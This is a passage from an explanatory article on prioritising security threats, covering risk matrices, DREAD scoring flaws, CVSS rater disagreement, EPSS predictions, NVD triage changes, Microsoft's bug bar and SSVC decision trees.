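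Compression can also reverse a ranking. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent", although the smaller one happens 840 times as often. The ten-pound leak then gets the higher rating because each spill is bigger, even though the smaller leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

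Hubbard and Evans (2010), in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment*, extended the criticism from matrices to judgemental scoring methods in general. Hubbard had already argued in a 2009 book that people make the compression worse by using only part of the scale. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a management blog, Hubbard found that 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. A scale used this way does little to separate threats, even if the responses clustered partly because most of the projects really were middling.

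### A reversal, step by step

Put likelihood and impact on scales from 0 to 1, where an impact of 1 is the worst loss the company could suffer, and cut each scale at one third and two thirds. Two threats then come out as follows:

- **Threat A** has likelihood 0.35 and impact 0.35. Its risk is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12, and its rating is medium-medium.
- **Threat B** has likelihood 0.32 and impact 0.66. Its risk is 0.32 × 0.66 = 0.21, and its rating is low-medium.

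B has over 70% more risk than A but a lower rating. If the worst loss is $1 million, the team would rank an expected loss of about $122,000 above one of about $211,000. Relabelling the bands can't correct this, because A's rating is at least as high as B's on both scales. The bands don't show that B is just below the cut-offs for likelihood and high impact.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

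Since no matrix can rank every pair correctly, Cox asked what a matrix could reasonably guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in likelihood and impact can't take a threat straight from green to red.
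- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, as far as possible. Cox requires this only for red and green.

The last condition needs its exception because the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, while points with the same product of likelihood and impact lie on a curve that slopes downwards. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, such a curve would cross the edge and run through both cells. Some points in the green cell would then have a higher product than some in the red cell, which would break weak consistency.

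For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one arrangement meets all the conditions:

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Green |

Threats A and B are still in the wrong order here, with A in yellow and B in green. The order is certain to be right only when one threat is red and the other green. If threats were spread evenly over the table, that would cover about 12% of pairs. Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

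All 30 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed broke at least one of Cox's rules, even though those rules set a modest standard.

Breaking Cox's conditions is sometimes reasonable, though. The consistent matrix colours a 30% chance of the worst possible loss green, which few managers would accept. Koch and colleagues instead gave high priority to any threat with the top score on either scale. Cox's conditions take likelihood times impact as the true measure of risk, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection to that product applies here too. A company that a single loss could ruin has good reason to colour that corner of the matrix red, provided that nobody reads the colours as a ranking by expected loss.

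### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most alarming result concerns threats whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains it with a two-by-two matrix. A threat is low risk if its likelihood and impact are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. In the example, each threat's likelihood and impact add up to the same fixed number.

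Suppose that number is 0.75 and the boundary on each scale is 0.5. Three of the possible threats look like this:

| Likelihood | Impact | Matrix rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The product is largest when likelihood and impact are about equal, and these threats fall in the matrix's low cell. Every threat in that cell has a risk above 0.125, and every threat in the two medium cells has a risk below 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a low or a medium threat was worse would therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

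Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this happens with real hazards. They used twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, where the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The infections in the low category had risks ranging from 0.003 to 3, so range compression was severe. But the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one with a greater risk. That error appeared only when they added artificial infections from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their risks were smaller than that of a real virus it rated low.

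A strong negative correlation is therefore not enough to make a matrix useless. The problem in Cox's example also depends on where the threats lie relative to the boundaries. In the blood study, each band covered a tenfold range, which suited hazards of such different sizes.

It is unclear whether likelihood and impact are positively or negatively correlated for software threats. Vatanpour and colleagues expect a negative correlation wherever people have already worked hardest to prevent the worst harms. Attackers make the correlation more positive, because they put more effort into targets that are worth more. If likelihood and impact rise together, most threats will be low on both or high on both, and a matrix will order them fairly well. A team can plot its own threats to see which pattern they follow, but the plot is only as reliable as the team's estimates of likelihood and impact.

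### Why DREAD's average is not an expected loss

DREAD has another problem that better scales wouldn't solve. Suppose a team could measure likelihood and loss exactly, so that Stevens's objection no longer applied, and that each point of likelihood stood for 10 percentage points and each point of damage for $10,000.

| Threat | Likelihood | Loss | Scores | Average | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
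| Nuisance | 90% | $10,000 | 9 and 1 | 5 | $9,000 |
| Break-in | 50% | $50,000 | 5 and 5 | 5 | $25,000 |

The two threats have the same average, but the break-in's expected loss is nearly three times the nuisance's. Adding ten percentage points of likelihood would raise the expected loss by $1,000 for the nuisance and $5,000 for the break-in, yet each average would rise by half a point. An average gives added likelihood the same weight regardless of the damage. Three of DREAD's five factors mainly concern likelihood, which is why pop-up windows could score the same as the end of the universe in LeBlanc's example.

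OWASP's method avoids part of this problem. As *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains, the method averages the likelihood and impact scores separately and combines the two averages only in the last step. A high likelihood therefore can't simply make up for a trivial impact, but the scores are still ordinal, so the result isn't an expected loss either.

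Adding would be correct if the scores were logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same amount, so adding points multiplies the quantities. DREAD's factors suit this reading. A rough expected loss for each attacker who goes looking would be the chance that they find the flaw, times the chance that they can exploit it, times the chance that the attack works, times the harm per user, times the number of users.

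Adding ratings with equal weight works only if a point multiplies the risk by the same amount on every factor. Suppose reproducibility runs from a 1% chance of success to 100%, and damage from $1 per user to $1 million. On a scale of 1 to 10, a point of reproducibility then multiplies the risk by about 1.7 and a point of damage by about 4.6. DREAD gives the two equal weight, but damage should get three times as much. Krisper describes a similar fault in any method that mixes linear and logarithmic scales. A team could repair DREAD by adjusting for these differences, but it would first have to say what each level meant in probabilities, dollars or people. It could then just multiply those estimates.

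### How much a rough score can do

Statisticians have argued over Stevens's rules since he proposed them. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who apply the typology ignore the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The rule against averaging ordinal scores is better treated as a warning than as a ban. Schools, for example, average exam grades and learn something about their pupils from the results.

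There is evidence that adding up rough scores can beat expert judgement. Hubbard called the common risk-scoring methods "borderline or worthless" but made an exception for work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes found that simple weighted sums outperformed clinicians' intuition, even when the weights came from intuition. As Eight to Late explains, people are good at picking out the important factors but poor at combining them. However, researchers had checked those sums against patients' outcomes. The published versions of DREAD have had about their closest equivalent in OpenStack's comparison with three earlier ratings, which had poor results.

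A rough order may also be all that a team needs. If it has forty threats and time to fix ten, the order within the top ten doesn't matter, and swapping the tenth and eleventh does little harm when they are nearly equal. This is a good argument for triage by rough scores, but it fails when threats with similar scores would cause very different losses. That is most likely in the top band, which has no upper limit. The team should therefore estimate the actual loss for every threat in the top band, even if it scores the rest roughly.

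Critics of scoring usually recommend using probabilities and money instead. Defenders reply that nobody has the data, and they have a point. The online shop's expected loss was put at $140,000 a year, but the uncertainty from the tester's ten trials alone gives a range of $86,000 to $194,000, even if the other inputs are exact. Reporting only the $140,000 is therefore no less falsely precise than reporting a DREAD score of 7.4.

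Krisper proposes carrying the whole range through the calculation. He admits that quantitative methods can also leave out important factors, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right. But probabilities can eventually be checked against what happens. If a team gives twenty threats a 10% chance each and twelve of them happen, its estimates were too low. The team can't check an exploitability score of 7 this way unless it has said what should happen if the score is right.

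Bands can be tested in a similar way if they have a definite meaning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives forecasters a way to score warnings from a matrix against what happened, using rainfall in Sydney as an example. On average, the method penalises a missed event more than a false alarm. It works in other fields if the matrix models the risk adequately. It therefore supports matrices with defined bands and recorded outcomes, but most threat models don't have both.

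Many users defend matrices as a communication aid. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reported that when Bratvold presented the oil industry findings, practitioners in the audience replied that matrices were good for communication despite their flaws. He answered that they led to "the wrong conversation". His own paper, however, concedes in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing because any discussion of the risks helps. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices as a way to start a discussion, but they don't want the colours to determine the decision.

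People who know the objections well still multiply scores. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in particle therapy for cancer, multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, while acknowledging that the product has no formal validity as a ratio and is "not reliably suited for prioritization". In FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, Jones, who created the FAIR method of estimating losses in money, accepts ordinal ratings but objects to multiplying them.

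A lack of data doesn't justify averaging likelihood with impact, because a team can multiply two rough estimates just as easily. It also doesn't justify claiming that a threat scoring 8 is twice as bad as one scoring 4. Arbitrary labels are easier to deal with, since a team can recalculate its list using 1, 2, 5 and then 1, 4, 5 in place of 1, 2, 3. Threats that stay near the top each time probably belong there, and the ones that move are worth discussing.

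## Whether raters agree and whether scores predict attacks

A DREAD or PASTA ranking also depends on the people who score the threats. Relabelling the scale won't help if two engineers would score the same threat differently. Agreed scores are also of little use if attackers ignore the highest-ranked threats. Researchers have tested rating schemes for both problems, but they have rarely tested DREAD.

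*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* calls DREAD's categories "highly subjective" and says they produce inconsistent scores. Sullivan made the same complaint using two invented people, Doug and Tina. The closest thing to an experiment is in *QuantTM* (2024), which presents a method for estimating the financial cost of threats. In its evaluation, one expert tried DREAD and gave ranges instead of single scores. That is consistent with Cogley's trouble telling a 7 from an 8, but one rater can't show how much two raters would differ. Most of the useful evidence is about CVSS, which researchers have studied for much longer.

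### What goes into a CVSS score

In version 3.1 of CVSS, the rater makes eight choices about a flaw:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low, high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
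| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to take part | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How badly the attack harms each of the three | None, low, high |

Each choice has a fixed number. If the scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the numbers for the first four metrics, separately combines the three impact numbers, and adds the two results. Scores are medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

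Suppose a browser has a flaw that lets a malicious web page take over the visitor's computer. The attack comes over the network, is easy and needs no account, but the victim has to open the page. If a rater marks harm as high on all three counts and scope as unchanged, the score is 8.8 (high). A rater who calls the attack vector local, because the flawed code runs on the victim's machine, gets 7.8. A rater who keeps "network" but thinks the harm spreads beyond the browser gets 9.6 (critical).

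Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) compared the version 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of 0.13 points. The formula therefore reflects those experts' judgement well, but they could still be wrong about which flaws matter to attackers.

### How far CVSS users agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person rated four of eight flaws, all of common types. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had called troublesome.

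| Flaw | Metric | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome flaw | Attack vector | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw | Attack vector | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% |
| Malicious code in a link to a website | User interaction | Required, 76% | None, 24% |
| Malicious code stored on a website | User interaction | Required, 58% | None, 42% |
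| Five different flaws | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed, about 40% |

The scope results are the worst. The official guidance rates scope as "changed" for the two website flaws and "unchanged" for the other three, but the raters split about 60–40 on all five. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The raters seem to have answered more from habit than from the facts of each flaw.

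Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again. Of the 59, 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed band. Some of the disagreement between colleagues may therefore come from individuals rating inconsistently, which a meeting to settle differences wouldn't remove.

More years of CVSS experience did not make participants more accurate. Consulting the official documents while scoring did help, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing a physical attack vector to force a low score, which a reader could not detect from the score alone.

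Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that people already argued about, so their results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole. An older survey they summarise, by Holm and Afridi (2015), is a better guide to ordinary flaws. Its 384 participants each scored ten flaws with CVSS version 2, seven of them chosen at random from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In 38% of cases, the participant's severity differed from the NVD's, though the NVD's analysts may have been wrong in some of those cases.

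CVSS 4.0 has eleven base metrics and no longer includes scope, the least reliable choice in the 2023 study. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, reports encouraging agreement between raters using the new version. Eight raters assessed 25 possible threats to the protocol's design. They answered the CVSS 4.0 questions and ten more about AI agents, and a formula turned their answers into severity bands. Two raters' answers about the same threat produced the same band 92% of the time.

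This is closer to DREAD's task than the CVSS surveys are, because the raters were judging threats in a design. But bands can hide differences between individual answers, and the 92% doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high when most threats belong in one or two bands. The questionnaire also specified which architecture the raters should assume. That probably increased agreement a good deal, and a team can easily do the same by writing down its assumptions before anyone scores.

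### Precision and recall

Raters could agree perfectly on scores that don't predict attacks. Testing whether scores predict attacks requires comparing them with what attackers later did, usually by calculating precision and recall.

Suppose a company has 100 known flaws in its software, and attackers will target five of them this year. The company repairs 20, including four of those five. Precision is the share of repaired flaws that attackers target, 4/20 or 20%. Recall is the share of targeted flaws that the company repaired, 4/5 or 80%. Repairing all 100 would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 5%. Choosing 20 flaws at random would catch one of the five on average, so the company's method caught four times as many as chance would.

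Precision matters because most repairs turn out to be unnecessary. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of flaws are published each year and that attackers use only a small fraction of them.

### Do high CVSS scores pick out the attacked flaws?

Allodi and Massacci, in *How CVSS is DOSsing Your Patching Policy*, used a case-control study, a method from research on smoking and lung cancer. Researchers take people who have the disease and comparable people who don't, and compare how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci replaced the disease with a real attack recorded by the security company Symantec, and the suspected cause with a high CVSS score. They also looked at flaws with publicly available exploit code and flaws with exploits for sale on the black market.

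In the 2014 journal version, they concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than fixing flaws at random. Published exploit code was a better warning sign, and fixing flaws with a black-market exploit reduced risk the most.

CVSS does somewhat better in newer figures. The first two rows below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the last two, which cover January to May 2026, come from its *Performance*. EPSS is a rival score that estimates the chance of an attack.

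| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS, with the cut-off set for similar recall | 6% | 47% | About 75% |
| CVSS 7 or higher, 2026 | 50.5% | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| CVSS 9 or higher, 2026 | 14.4% | 9.5% | 40.4% |

A company that repaired a random half of all flaws would cover about half of the attacked ones, so a cut-off of 7 is roughly one and a half times better than chance, and a cut-off of 9 is nearly three times better. CVSS scores therefore help somewhat to predict attacks, but a company that uses a cut-off of 7 spends about 94% of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks in the following month.

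Empirical Security sells EPSS support and its own prediction models, so it benefits when CVSS looks bad. The comparison is also a little unfair, because CVSS measures severity, not the likelihood of attack. But 59% of participants in Wunder and colleagues' study said they used CVSS to set priorities, so it matters how well it predicts attacks.

### How EPSS works

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, gives every published flaw a probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that also maintains CVSS, publishes new scores daily. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, the CVSS metrics, mentions online and whether exploit code is public (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). A machine learning model compares these with past attacks. EPSS does not account for how much harm an attack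 would do or what defences a particular company has.

The first version of EPSS used 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet, and the third used about 1,500. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a test of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 on this test, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

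These are the makers' own figures, and Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or code. Outsiders can still check the forecasts by comparing old daily scores, which are public, with what happened next.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, did this with version 4. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication and took the top 5% under each system. They then counted how many of these flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added in the next 180 days to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

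| Flaws published | Total | Top 5% | Later in the catalogue | Of these, in CVSS's top 5% | Of these, in EPSS's top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January–March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 flaws in the first period. The top 5% by EPSS included eight times as many, and the top 5% by CVSS two and a half times as many. In the second period the two scores did about equally well, but 11 flaws are too few to conclude much from. More than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither score's top 5%.

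EPSS had a precision of 0.8% in the first period, compared with 47% in Empirical Security's figures. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of an attack. Empirical Security counts any sign of exploitation, which it sees for about 12,000 flaws a month, old and new. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new entries in a much smaller catalogue and left out flaws that CISA had listed within the first 30 days.

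### Ties

Martinuz and Ceravolo also found that CVSS hardly distinguished between the flaws it scored highest. In the first period, 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, but only 1,678 of them fit in the top 5%. The researchers gave those places to the flaws published earliest. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, CVSS's top 5% could have included three to nine of the 40 attacked flaws. In the second period the range was one to five, so the tie-breaking rule alone determined whether CVSS beat EPSS.

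Many flaws score exactly 9.8 because the CVSS formula gives that score to any flaw that an attacker can exploit easily over the network, without an account or a victim's help, if the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high and the scope is unchanged. CVSS has at most 101 possible scores for tens of thousands of flaws a year. EPSS probabilities are much finer, and never more than 19 flaws tied at the cut-off.

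DREAD has even fewer possible scores. The original average can take 46 values, and the 2003 total can take only 11. A team that rates 40 threats with the 2003 version will therefore give at least four of them the same total. Teams rarely say how they break such ties, although the choice may determine which threats they fix.

### Different scores, different lists

Koscinski and colleagues ran four rating systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. According to the summary in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the systems don't all measure the same thing. But a company that treats a single score as its measure of risk is in effect choosing one of four very different rankings.

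*FORGE* (2026), which describes an AI system for testing exploits, cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter CISA's catalogue. EPSS's inputs include public exploit code and online discussion, which may appear only after attacks have begun. In such cases the score reflects attacks already under way more than it predicts them. EPSS also counts exploit code without checking that it works.

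### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

Many companies take their CVSS scores from the NVD, which NIST runs. Until recently, NIST aimed to analyse every flaw listed there. The number of reported flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026), and in early 2026 the number was nearly a third higher than a year before. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

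That month NIST gave up the goal and began to focus on the most dangerous flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST will no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation that registered the flaw has supplied one. NIST also moved unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though users can ask by e-mail for a particular flaw to be analysed.

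The organisation that registers a flaw is often the company that made the software. In the 2025 data, organisations other than NIST had already supplied about 76% of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used. When the researchers discarded those scores, the number of attacked flaws in CVSS's top 5% fell from five to one, so scores from other organisations are better than none. But experienced raters often disagree, which made a second opinion useful, and many flaws won't get one. A team that imports a CVSS score should record who assigned it.

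### How quickly a rating goes out of date

One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data was published on 19 December 2025. A week later, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 0.035. By 30 days after publication, NIST had supplied its own CVSS score of 8.8, which moved the flaw out of CVSS's top 5%, and the EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March. A company that used CVSS would have lowered the flaw's priority while the danger was growing.

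Attackers often move faster than this. CISA had listed 70 of the flaws from the 2025 period by the seventh day after publication, another 22 by day 30 and 40 more over the following 180 days. Of the 132 flaws that reached the catalogue in those seven months, 53% were therefore listed within a week, and the attacks had started before the listings. For early 2026 the counts were 27, 6 and 11, which puts 61% in the first week. There are too few flaws to establish a trend from this rise, and we can't tell from the counts whether attackers used AI.

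AI will probably increase the number of known flaws. Empirical Security says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge of AI-discovered flaws. EPSS suits that situation better than a score that a committee reviews every quarter, because a computer updates it daily.

DREAD scores also go out of date, and nothing updates them automatically. Doug's 2 for exploitability was out of date from the start because he didn't know about the free tools that Tina mentioned. Any low exploitability score that assumes attackers lack skill will need review as tools improve, including AI systems that can write exploits. A team could write the reason beside the score ("needs an expert") and check every few months whether it still holds.

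### What carries over to threats in a design

The findings on agreement probably apply to DREAD too, and if anything its raters would agree less. CVSS raters judge an existing flaw by choosing from a few options with written definitions. Someone scoring a design on DREAD's original scale has to choose from ten mostly undefined levels, for a threat that may never become a flaw. The 2003 table of levels should produce more agreement than the original scale, but nobody seems to have tested it.

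PASTA is more directly exposed to disagreement between raters because its fifth stage includes CVSS scoring, as Shevchenko and colleagues show in their outline of the method. If the online shop's engineers disagree about a flaw's scope, that can affect which weaknesses they carry forward into the attack tree.

The results on prediction carry over much less well. EPSS learns from thousands of flaws that attackers have already used, and many companies run the same flawed software. A threat in the design of one company's support tool has no such history, and no age, public exploit code or online discussion, so EPSS has no data to use. The fact that CVSS predicts only modestly better than chance also does not show that DREAD predicts badly.

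A team would also struggle to test its own predictions. If it fixes every threat that scores above 8, attacks that rely on them should fail, so high scores will not be followed by successful attacks. To test the scores, the team would have to count attempted attacks as well as successful ones and keep the scores of the threats it did not fix.

EPSS is still useful in a PASTA model for known flaws in third-party components, provided that nobody copies the score straight into the attack tree. Suppose the shop uses a payment library with a flaw that has an EPSS score of 0.1, which means a 10% chance that somebody exploits it somewhere in the next 30 days. The probability in the tree should be the chance that criminals exploit it against this shop within a year. The longer period raises the figure, but the shop is only one of many possible targets, which lowers it, perhaps by far more.

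### Threats that never reach the list

Shevchenko and colleagues' remark about threats missed with STRIDE is based on *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in teams to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. They used STRIDE's standard catalogue of threats, and the researchers compared each team's report with the catalogue threats that applied to the system.

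In the first two years, the ten teams found an average of 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Precision was 81%, but recall was 36%. In the third year, four teams analysed a more complicated version of the system, with 76% precision and 31% recall.

If teams were as likely to miss a serious threat as a minor one, about two in three lists would omit the worst threat, however well the teams ranked the threats they found. The true share is probably lower, since serious threats may be easier to notice, but the study didn't measure severity. The participants were students working on a single system, and professionals who know their own product might find more threats. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most, according to Shostack.

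The best team found 53 threats and missed two, though it also reported 15 that were wrong. The worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats, but those that rated the search as difficult tended to, perhaps because they had noticed how much there was to look for.

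## Other ways to decide what to fix first

Microsoft's bug bar, SSVC, OWASP's risk rating and FAIR are alternatives to DREAD and PASTA. They differ in what people have to judge and in whether they produce a severity, an action, a rating or a sum of money.

### Microsoft's bug bar

With a bug bar, nobody gives a flaw a score. The person who reports it chooses a STRIDE category, notes whether the flaw is in a server or in a client (software on a user's own machine), and finds the description that fits the attack. The table gives the severity. These rows, in shortened form, come from the version that Microsoft currently uses for Windows:

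| Where | What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Run code remotely without logging in | Critical |
| Server | Run code remotely after logging in | Important |
| Server | Crash the system with a single packet, without logging in | Important |
| Server | Use up all the connections, but only while holding them open | Moderate |
| Server | Stop a domain controller (which checks a network's logins) after logging in | Important |
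| Client | Damage the system so badly that it needs reinstalling | Important |
| Client | Crash the whole machine with a document | Moderate |
| Client | Crash one program with a picture | Low |

Most of these conditions are facts that two people can check. Doug and Tina, who scored the same SQL injection flaw 3.8 and 10, would have to find out whether an attacker needs to log in and whether the injected commands can run code. If an anonymous attacker can run code, the flaw is critical. If a logged-in user can only alter the database, it is important in a "common or default scenario" and moderate in a "specific scenario". Doug and Tina might still disagree about which scenario an administration page belongs to, but that would change the severity by only one level.

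Microsoft also defines some of the disputed terms. It counts typing in a web address as "extensive user interaction", but not clicking a link in an e-mail. A definition like this should help, since the CVSS raters in Wunder and colleagues' study split 58 to 42 over user interaction for one flaw. However, nobody seems to have tested how well users of the bug bar agree with each other.

Sullivan made severity ratings harder to manipulate when he added the bug bar to Microsoft's bug-tracking software. Users choose the effect and its scope, and the software fills in the severity. A team with a business reason can raise the final severity but can't lower it.

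The bug bar also puts internal finds and outside reports on one scale. Microsoft's response centre rates reported flaws with this table, which has no entry for discoverability, so a flaw keeps its severity when somebody publishes it. But the severity also stays the same when attacks begin, so the team needs another way to decide how soon to act.

People still had to set the rows, and Microsoft has changed them. In the sample that Sullivan published in 2010, a flaw that let a logged-in user permanently stop a server was rated moderate. In the current table, it is important if the server is high-value, such as a domain controller. Microsoft uses a separate table for online services, where severity depends partly on how sensitive the exposed data is. Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, can be rated anywhere from low to critical.

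Other companies can't use these tables unchanged, because their products and data differ. Microsoft's training page *Prioritize security issues* tells teams to follow their own organisation's bug bar. To write one, colleagues have to argue about whether administration pages matter more than ordinary ones, but they can do this once, before anyone's code or release date depends on the answer.

A bug bar has only four main levels, so it produces even more ties than DREAD. A team with thirty flaws rated important still has to choose which to fix first.

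### SSVC: from answers to an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a severity rating. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in 2019, according to the agency's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Companies that write software and those that run it use different decision trees because they make different decisions.

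CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* contains the current tree for an organisation that has to install a fix. It has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of an exploit, a public example of one, or an active attack?
- **System exposure:** is access to the system small, controlled or open?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
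- **Human impact:** is the combined harm to people and to the organisation's essential work low, medium, high or very high?

Suppose the online shop's web server has a flaw that lets attackers run commands. Somebody has published exploit code, but nobody has reported an attack. The server is open to the internet, and a script could find and attack others like it. An attack would take the website down for days, but customers could still order through the mobile app and nobody would get hurt, so human impact is medium. These answers lead to "scheduled", which means the shop installs the fix during regular maintenance.

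The table shows how the action changes as attackers make progress. It also shows the result for a hospital with the same exposed server, where human impact is high because an attack could kill a patient.

| Exploitation | Shop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Public example | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

"Out-of-cycle" means fixing the flaw at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means assigning everyone to the fix and pausing normal operations if necessary. The least urgent action is "defer", which neither organisation reaches here.

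SSVC's designers deliberately avoided numbers. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that numbers are most useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and that neither is yet true of software flaws. It gives the example of a CVSS score of 8.9. CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, so this one is about 60% high and 40% critical. A company that uses the cut-off of 9.0 still treats it as high.

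SSVC doesn't use numbers, so nobody adds or multiplies arbitrary labels. In its published decision tree, a worse answer to any question never leads to a less urgent action. SSVC also replaces DREAD's guess about discoverability with evidence of exploits and attacks, which a team can look up.

But the tree still has sharp boundaries, and its designers had to choose an action for each of the 72 combinations of answers. They assigned "scheduled" to 42 of them, so ties remain common. The tree is also inconsistent with the notes beside it. According to the notes, a flaw with very high human impact is out-of-cycle even without any sign of an exploit, but in the tree this is true only if the system is also open and the attack can be automated.

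A flaw in an insulin pump shows how much the choice of actions matters. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who records a radio command to the pump and replays it, giving the patient an unwanted and possibly fatal dose. Under the first version of SSVC, the hospital's action was "out-of-cycle". In the current tree it appears to be "scheduled", because an attacker who has to be near the patient can't easily automate the attack. The current definition of human impact doesn't cover a case in which a patient could die and one of the hospital's essential functions fails, but a rating of either high or very high leads to "scheduled" here. A hospital might reasonably want faster action, and CERT/CC encourages organisations to set the actions according to their own appetite for risk.

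Raters can also disagree about the answers. Spring and colleagues had six analysts rate nine flaws and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for exploitation, 0.12 for safety impact, 0.15 for mission impact and 0.30 for the final action. Five of the six analysts were designing the system, everyone had the same description of each flaw, and they had met to discuss their differences. The designers then rewrote several definitions but did not repeat the test. SSVC therefore seems to make the facts about attacks easy to agree on but leaves harm nearly as hard to judge as it was with DREAD.

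Companies don't have to answer every question themselves. CISA's version of the tree has five inputs, and the US vulnerability database now includes CISA's answers to three of them for the flaws it has assessed. *SSVC.pm* (2026), a post about software for working with SSVC, explains that no outside feed can supply the other two because they concern the user's own mission and the public's well-being.

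### OWASP's sixteen factors

OWASP's method is closer to DREAD. Most of its sixteen factors have between three and five defined options, each with its own score:

| Group | Factors | Options for one factor |
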